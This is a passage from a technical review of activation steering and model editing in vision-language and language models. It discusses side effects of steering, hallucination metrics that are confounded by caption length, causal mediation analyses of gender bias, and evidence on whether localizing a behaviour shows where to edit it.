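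*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods on two text-only language models. No method that steers hidden states had a better trade-off than prompting between the intended effect and side effects, and stronger steering usually increased both. VLMs may differ because a prompt can't easily supply visual information that the model fails to use, but prompting is still the obvious thing to try first when the goal is only to change style or wording.

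### Inputs that respond weakly or in the opposite direction

Steering can raise average accuracy even when it spoils many correct answers. If it corrects 20 answers out of 100 and spoils 12, accuracy rises by 8 points. Gan and colleagues' vectors lowered accuracy slightly in 2 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, but the paper's averages don't show how many answers became worse.

The best figures for individual inputs come from text-only models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering moved 3 to 50% of samples, depending on the dataset, opposite to the intended direction. Steering was more reliable when the differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, which matches the correlation that Khayatan and colleagues found for concept shifts. An engineer can check this similarity before steering.

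One fixed vector is unsuitable for some goals because the right behaviour depends on the input. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) give the example of safety, where a model should refuse to help with a crime but suggest consulting an expert when someone asks for financial advice. They compute a separate vector for each input by running the model on it with a desirable and an undesirable continuation and subtracting the resulting states. This needs no training, but it requires knowing the right behaviour for each input in advance, so they train a small network to predict the vector. They report that the predicted vectors reduced hallucinations and unsafe answers more than a fixed average vector did.

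### Transfer to other prompts, images and models

A vector can work on inputs that differ from the prompt used to build it. *Gaze Heads* (2026) tests a vector that changes which panel of a picture strip a VLM's answer refers to. It succeeded in 92 to 99% of cases with three new wordings of the question, and in 90 to 97% with strips of three to six panels. But these tests all used the same kind of picture and nearly the same task. Gan and colleagues' five datasets are a harder test because the pictures differ more. The average gain per dataset ranged from 3.8 to 19.6 points.

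Whether text can supply vectors for images seems to depend on where they are added. Rajaram and colleagues built vectors from class names, using either the unembedding matrix or hidden states of the words, and these changed LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions no better than random vectors. Gan and colleagues' vectors also came from text, but they worked mainly through the text tokens. On CV-Bench questions about position, adding them to text tokens improved the three models by 7.3, 4.0 and 6.7 points. Adding them to image tokens changed the scores by +2.7, −0.7 and +3.3. (With 150 test questions, 7.3 points is 11 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise.)

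*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found vectors that can steer both images and text, but vectors transferred from one to the other had to be added at greater strength. Transfer between models is less promising. Khayatan and colleagues computed new vectors for each model, and even then the share of gendered terms they neutralised ranged from 32 to 80%.

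### Fewer errors because the captions are shorter

A vector meant to reduce hallucinations may do so by making the model write less. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods, VTI and Nullu, on 1,000 COCO images. VTI gets its direction by comparing images with partly masked copies. The paper's own method, MESA, trains a small network to find a direction more specific to hallucination. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5.

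| Method | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 |
| Nullu | 44.8% | 13.0% | 75.1% | 97.8 |
| MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 |

With VTI, the share of captions containing a hallucination (CHAIR_s) fell by 17%, but the captions also became 19% shorter. Shorter captions have lower CHAIR_s because they have fewer chances to include an invented object. CHAIR_i, which accounts for the number of objects mentioned, fell by only 10%. Cutting the unedited captions to the same length would show how much of the improvement remains after accounting for length. With all three methods, the captions also mentioned fewer of the real objects, and MESA's recall fell further when Zhang and colleagues increased its strength.

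*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) found the same pattern in six methods that change attention or the choice of words instead of adding vectors. Lower hallucination scores often came with less informative captions, and the gains did not reliably carry over to MMStar, a broader test of visual ability.

### Three possible mechanisms

The side effects could arise because a direction mixes several concepts. Zhang and colleagues tested this for VTI by forcing LLaVA through the same captions with and without steering, and comparing the score of the end-of-text marker with that of the best alternative. VTI narrowed the gap at each step, so its direction also pushes the model to stop writing. Their attempt to isolate hallucination gave less clear results. They trained MESA's network with two goals, one to imitate hallucinated output and one to preserve normal output. Training with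 only the preservation goal lowered CHAIR_s to 41.6%, while training with only the imitation goal lowered it to 46.4%. If the imitation goal alone had isolated hallucination, it should have worked better than the preservation goal.

Overlap between steering vectors is also not enough to predict side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three text-only models. The similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the effects. For some pairs, steering behaviour A increased B, but steering B reduced A. Cosine similarity can't account for this difference because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered. The layers after the edit must have responded differently to the two vectors.

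Steering may also be weak because a model stores the same information in many places, so an edit to some of them leaves the rest intact. Khayatan and colleagues tested part of this by steering different sets of tokens. Steering all tokens had the largest effect, steering only text tokens had a smaller one, and steering only the generated words had little. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found visual information spread over the whole sequence and therefore steered every position, but this improved results by only 3.4%, or 3.8% with a sparse autoencoder. Steering too few positions therefore can't be the only reason the effect is weak.

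Later layers might also partly cancel the added vector. This is plausible, but none of these VLM studies tests it. To test it, a researcher could add a vector at one layer, measure how much of it remains after each later layer, and compare the result with that for a random vector of the same length. Cancellation by later layers can't explain the side effects of Khayatan and colleagues' answer vectors in LLaVA, because they added those vectors at the last layer.

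## Whether finding the sensitive layer shows where to edit

Most of the edits so far required choosing a layer, which researchers usually did by trial. A more principled approach would be to edit the layer where gender information most affects the answer. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), by Zhipeng Zhao, Wenxu Wang and colleagues (not the ViD team), tests this idea. They measured how much changes at each layer affected a model's answers, then edited six layers of LLaVA-1.5. Editing the second most sensitive layer had barely any effect. The experiment's problems make it weak evidence by itself, but in cleaner tests on text-only models, sensitivity was also an unreliable guide to where to edit.

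### Total, indirect and direct effects

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a change into a part that passes through a chosen component and a part that does not. Here the change is swapping one word in the prompt. For a photograph of a female gardener, the model answers "Is there a female gardener in the photo?" and then the same question with "male" in place of "female". The outcome is the probability of "yes".

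To test a layer, Zhao, Wang and colleagues run the model on the wrong-gender question and blend that layer's hidden states with those from the right-gender question:

blended state = 0.4 × right-gender state + 0.6 × wrong-gender state

This is a partial form of activation replacement. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.80 for the right gender, 0.50 for the wrong gender, and 0.62 for the wrong gender with blended states. Then

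total effect = 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30

indirect effect = 0.50 − 0.62 = −0.12

direct effect = 0.62 − 0.80 = −0.18

The layer's share is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, which here is 40%. If blending had raised the probability to 0.85, the indirect effect would be −0.35, the direct effect +0.05 and the share 117%. A share above 100% therefore means only that the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

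The person in the photograph stays the same throughout. A good model should also show a negative total effect, because it should answer "yes" to the right gender and "no" to the wrong one. A perfect model would have a total effect of −1. The analysis therefore locates where the gender word influences the answer, and an unbiased model needs that influence too. To locate a stereotype, one could compare the effects for female nurses with those for female mechanics.

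Zhao, Wang and colleagues also report that blending raised the probability of a wrong "yes" in LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 0.10 to 0.44, which they interpret as a sign of implicit associations. But the blended states come partly from a question to which "yes" is correct, so some increase is likely even without a stereotype.

### Patterns across layers and architectures

The table shows each layer's share of the total effect on FACET images.

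| Model | Language layer 0 | Language layer 16 | Language layer 31 | Vision layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82% | 107% | 111% | 78–79% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 77% | 95% | 96% | 44% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 11% | 39% | 50% | 0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 5% | 25% | 37% | 0% |

In these five models, later language layers were more sensitive than earlier ones. In LLaVA-NeXT-13B and MiniCPM-V 2.6, the indirect effect was largest in the middle layer tested. Zhao, Wang and colleagues conclude that answers are most sensitive to changes in the language layers, and that the architecture determines how much the vision layers matter.

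The second conclusion conflicts with how these models work. Their vision encoders receive only the image, so their states are the same for both questions, and blending two identical states can't change the answer. The vision share should be 0% in every model, as it is for InstructBLIP in the table. The 34% in LLaVA-1.5-7B must come from something else in the procedure. This share hardly varies between vision layers and nearly equals that of the first language layer, so it could come from a constant error in the comparison between runs.

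The language shares are also hard to interpret. The hidden states after any language layer contain everything the model has computed about the question. Fully replacing them would turn the second run into a copy of the first, so every language layer would have a share of 100%. With a 40% blend, differences between layers would reflect how the remaining layers react to a mixture, not how much gender information passes through each layer. However, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that early layers barely responded to stronger blending, which doesn't fit complete replacement. They may have replaced only part of each layer's output.

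The pattern for InstructBLIP also changed with the prompt. When the question included gender and occupation, the indirect effect was −0.27 at language layer 31 and about −0.03 in the vision layers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report that the vision layers have the larger effect when the prompt leaves out the occupation and describes features such as skin tone or hair instead. But this was true for only two of the four prompts without an occupation, and the margins were small, such as −0.158 against −0.153. In the other two, language layer 31 still had the largest effect. With one prompt that included the occupation, the vision layers tied with language layer 0 and slightly exceeded layers 16 and 31.

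InstructBLIP answered "yes" to nearly every question that named the right gender in this test, so its answers may reveal little about the image. The results still support Zhao, Wang and colleagues' warning that a layer pattern found with one prompt may not apply to another.

### Sensitivity and the effect of an edit

To test whether sensitive layers are good places to edit, Zhao, Wang and colleagues edited three language layers and three vision layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one at a time, by multiplying some of the layer's feedforward weights by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Unlike the blending, this edit changes the weights, so it is not training-free. They then measured how much a bias score changed on 1,000 FACET samples.

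| Layer | Indirect effect | Weights × 0.5 | Weights × 0.7 | Weights × 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 0 | −0.0384 | +0.049 | +0.043 | +0.052 |
| Language 16 | −0.0685 | +0.010 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
| Language 31 | −0.0755 | +0.153 | +0.182 | +0.189 |
| Vision 0 | −0.0390 | +0.176 | +0.183 | +0.194 |
| Vision 15 | −0.0404 | +0.158 | +0.160 | +0.161 |
| Vision 23 | −0.0400 | +0.161 | +0.161 | +0.161 |

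At a multiplier of 0.7, language layer 16 had the second-largest indirect effect but changed the score by only 0.003. Language layer 31 and vision layer 0 changed it by almost the same amount, although one was nearly twice as sensitive as the other. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report a weak correlation (r = 0.33) between indirect effect and change in score, and conclude that their analysis doesn't identify the best layers to edit.

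The six pairs in the table give r = 0.18, not 0.33. Because the indirect effects are all negative, this positive value means the more sensitive layers responded slightly less to the edit. With only six layers, though, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment can't distinguish a weak relationship from a moderately strong one.

A bigger problem is that the size of the effect doesn't consistently follow the strength of the edit. A multiplier of 1 leaves the model unchanged, so 0.9 should have a smaller effect than 0.5. In language layer 31 and vision layer 0, it had a larger one. In vision layer 23, all three multipliers changed the score by exactly +0.161. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suspect that this edit did not reach the layer, which makes sense because LLaVA-1.5 takes its image features from the encoder's second-to-last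 layer and doesn't use layer 23, the last. But an edit that doesn't reach the model should leave the score unchanged. Whatever produced the +0.161 may also account for most of the change in the other vision layers.

### When a higher bias score counts as an improvement

The bias score is the average probability of "yes" to the wrong-gender question, so a higher score means more errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues define the change as the score after the edit minus the score before it. By that definition a positive change means more bias, but they describe it as a reduction in bias.

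If the definition is right, the edit to language layer 31 raised the score from 0.326 to 0.508, and LLaVA accepted the wrong gender more often. If the description is right and the sign of the change is reversed, the score fell to 0.144. This could be an improvement, but a model that says "no" to everything would score 0, which is even better.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues make a similar point about the vision layers. Weakening the encoder may damage the model's vision and make it answer "no" by default, which would look like less bias. They say this would inflate the bias score, but by their definition it would lower it. Measuring the probability of "yes" to the right-gender question after each edit would help distinguish damaged vision from reduced bias, because a model with less bias and intact vision should still answer "yes".

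Under either reading, the positive numbers don't show that any of these edits made LLaVA fairer.

### Image or language as the source of bias

Other studies disagree about whether bias comes mainly from the image side or the language side. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied causal mediation to GLIP, a model that finds objects in a picture from a list of category names. They measured bias through objects that GLIP reported but that were not in the picture:

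bias = sum over objects of |false-positive rate for men − false-positive rate for women|

If GLIP wrongly reports a handbag in 3% of the pictures of men and 8% of those of women, handbags add 0.05 to the total. On COCO, the total over 66 objects was 1.434, an average gap of about 2 percentage points per object. Randomly splitting the pictures of men into two halves and comparing them gave a total of 0.278, and the same test on the pictures of women gave 0.359, so most of the gap between men and women was not noise.

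Covering the person's pixels lowered the score by 32.6%, while replacing gender words in the text with "person" lowered it by 15.5%. On a second dataset, PASCAL-SENTENCE, the reductions were 13.0% and 5.6%. Weng and colleagues conclude that images contribute more to the bias than text.

The two interventions are not equivalent. Covering a person also hides their clothing, posture and anything they are holding, and it may reduce false detections of every kind. If the false detection rates for men and women both halve, the gap between them halves too. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the picture would test this. The text was only a list of categories, which probably limited its influence, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge.

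They then edited the image side and the text side. For the image, they used a face detector and a gender classifier to find each face, then averaged the picture's features with those of a face of the other gender. This reduced bias on COCO by 22.0%, compared with 7.8% for a similar edit to the text, and GLIP's detection score fell only from 46.6 to 46.2. In this case the diagnosis pointed to the better place to edit, but the choice was between two large components, and the image edit resembled the intervention used for the diagnosis, since both removed visible gender cues.

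In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned one side of a model on counter-stereotypical examples and froze the other. They treated the side whose training reduced the gender gap more as the more biased one. The gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women when the model identifies a person's gender. The table shows results for pictures of one person with an object related to an occupation.

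| Model and trained side | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unedited | 97% | 91% | 6 points |
| Text | 97% | 91% | 5 points |
| Vision | 97% | 97% | 0 points |
| PaliGemma2, unedited | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Text | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| Vision | 42% | 39% | 3 points |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that CLIP's vision encoder is more biased than its text encoder, and that the reverse is true of PaliGemma2. Training PaliGemma2's vision side closed most of the gap between men and women, but it did so by making the model worse at recognising both, so the training would have looked successful to anyone measuring only the gap.

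The method also does not separate the source of a bias from the place where training can correct it. PaliGemma2 has about 2.5 billion parameters on its text side and 0.5 billion on its vision side, and Kavuri and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain why training the text side worked better. Training a large language component could teach it to compensate for a bias in the image features.

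These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies changed different things. Changing the word "male" in a LLaVA prompt bypasses the vision encoder, while changing the person in the picture affects the vision encoder first. Running both tests on one model, with matched pictures such as those in SocialCounterfactuals, would show how much the sensitive layer's location depends on which input is changed.

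The layer that appears sensitive can also depend on how bias is measured. A model could wrongly detect handbags near women because of its image features, yet choose "male" in a forced choice because of a preference in its language model, so the two biases may be in different places. The ablations in CLIP pointed to a head in the vision encoder's last layer, while the gender scores for ambiguous pictures peaked in the language model's middle layers. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* found that even for one model and one task, features unrelated to gender can distort the measured bias.

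### The fairness seesaw

Lan and colleagues looked for bias in another way, by asking VLMs questions such as which gender would do a better job as a computer scientist. They told the models to treat any picture as a reference, not as strong evidence. The options included "male", "female", "both" and "equal". They counted a response as fair if it did not prefer a gender.

Lan and colleagues estimated how fair the answer would be at each of the last ten layers. In LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, fairness rose and fell between layers, peaked before the last layer, then dropped suddenly. They call this the "fairness seesaw". They also took the states before and after the attention step within a layer and passed each directly to the model's final layer. Sometimes one state produced a fair answer and the other a biased one.

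These readings share a weakness with the logit lens. The final layer normally receives states that all the earlier layers have processed, so skipping some of those layers may produce an answer the model was not going to give. The reading method could therefore account for part of the drop.

Their edit, RES-FAIR, averages the states that led to fair answers into a vector f and those that led to biased answers into a vector b. It projects b out of a hidden state, which gives v₁, and then strengthens the fair part:

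v₂ = λ₁λ₂ (v₁ · f / |f|²) f

Taken literally, this formula keeps only a multiple of f and discards everything else about the picture and the question. The software can't be doing this, because accuracy on the VQA 2.0 benchmark fell by at most 0.3 points. It probably adds the fair component to the rest of the state. As with the fixed projection of CLIP's text vectors, projecting out b also removes some of what b and f have in common.

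| Model | Fair answers, gender | Fair answers, race | VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 55% → 68% | 45% → 56% | 77.9% → 77.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 77% → 84% | 68% → 77% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70% → 82% | 68% → 73% | 78.6% → 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75% → 86% | 73% → 81% | 80.1% → 80.0% |

The shares of fair answers come from PAIRS, a set of matched pictures of people who differ in gender or race. The edit also made the models' probabilities for "male" and "female" more equal. But with poorly chosen weights, the edit damaged the models' text. One answer from Qwen2.5-VL-32B became "genders are no not non-equal".

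This is better evidence for an edit than anything in the LLaVA-1.5 experiment, since the target answers became more common and general accuracy hardly changed. But the vector f comes from states that produced words such as "equal" and "both", so the edit may mostly make those words more likely. That would help with questions about which gender is better at a job, but it may not stop a model from mistaking a female doctor for a nurse. The results also don't show that the seesaw identified the right layers. To show that, Lan and colleagues would have to compare their edit with the same edit at layers where fairness was stable.

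### Cleaner tests in text-only models

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of whether location predicts editing success. They used 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could complete correctly, such as the country where a university is located. To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of its subject, restored the model's original activations around one layer, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited the weights of single layers to insert a false answer.

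The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, the location result explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. One reason the location result added so little is that the edit worked almost everywhere. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with three other editing methods and with edits that erased or strengthened a fact. The location result never explained more than 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

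Their explanation is that restoring activations shows where the model carries a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can override that fact. Because each layer adds to a running sum, an edit at one layer can outweigh information from several others.

Hase and colleagues changed weights, but most of the VLM methods change hidden states. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) also changed hidden states in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They studied mathematical solutions in which a language model wrote a single wrong plus or minus sign. In all five models tested, the preference for the wrong sign usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. They then subtracted a direction for the minus sign from the hidden states.

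Removing one direction corrected 13 of 14 new errors in integration by parts on Llama-3.3-70B. Across all models and tasks, the success rate ranged from 4% to 93%. The edit almost never worked on Phi-4, although that model's errors were among the most clearly concentrated in late layers. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 15 of Phi-4's layers contributed to the sign, and that the raw score of the chosen sign was typically 17.8 higher than that of the other sign. That gap corresponds to odds of roughly 50 million to one, so removing one direction was rarely enough. Random directions of matched strength had no effect, which makes this a much better controlled test than the one on LLaVA-1.5.

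The layers that matter most for recalling a fact are sometimes also the best ones to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared each layer's importance for recall with how well edits worked there, in two models that write text by filling in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream also worked well in many later layers. An engineer can't know in advance which pattern a model will follow.

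A small trial edit seems to be a better guide. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to forecast how steering would affect a language model's answers about particular facts. Knowing where the model represented a fact added little to the forecast, while the response to a weak edit was the best predictor of the response to stronger ones. Choosing edits this way also caused less damage to related facts than using one fixed edit. The same approach could work for VLMs. An engineer could try a weak edit at several layers on a few labelled pictures, and include questions whose answers should stay the same.
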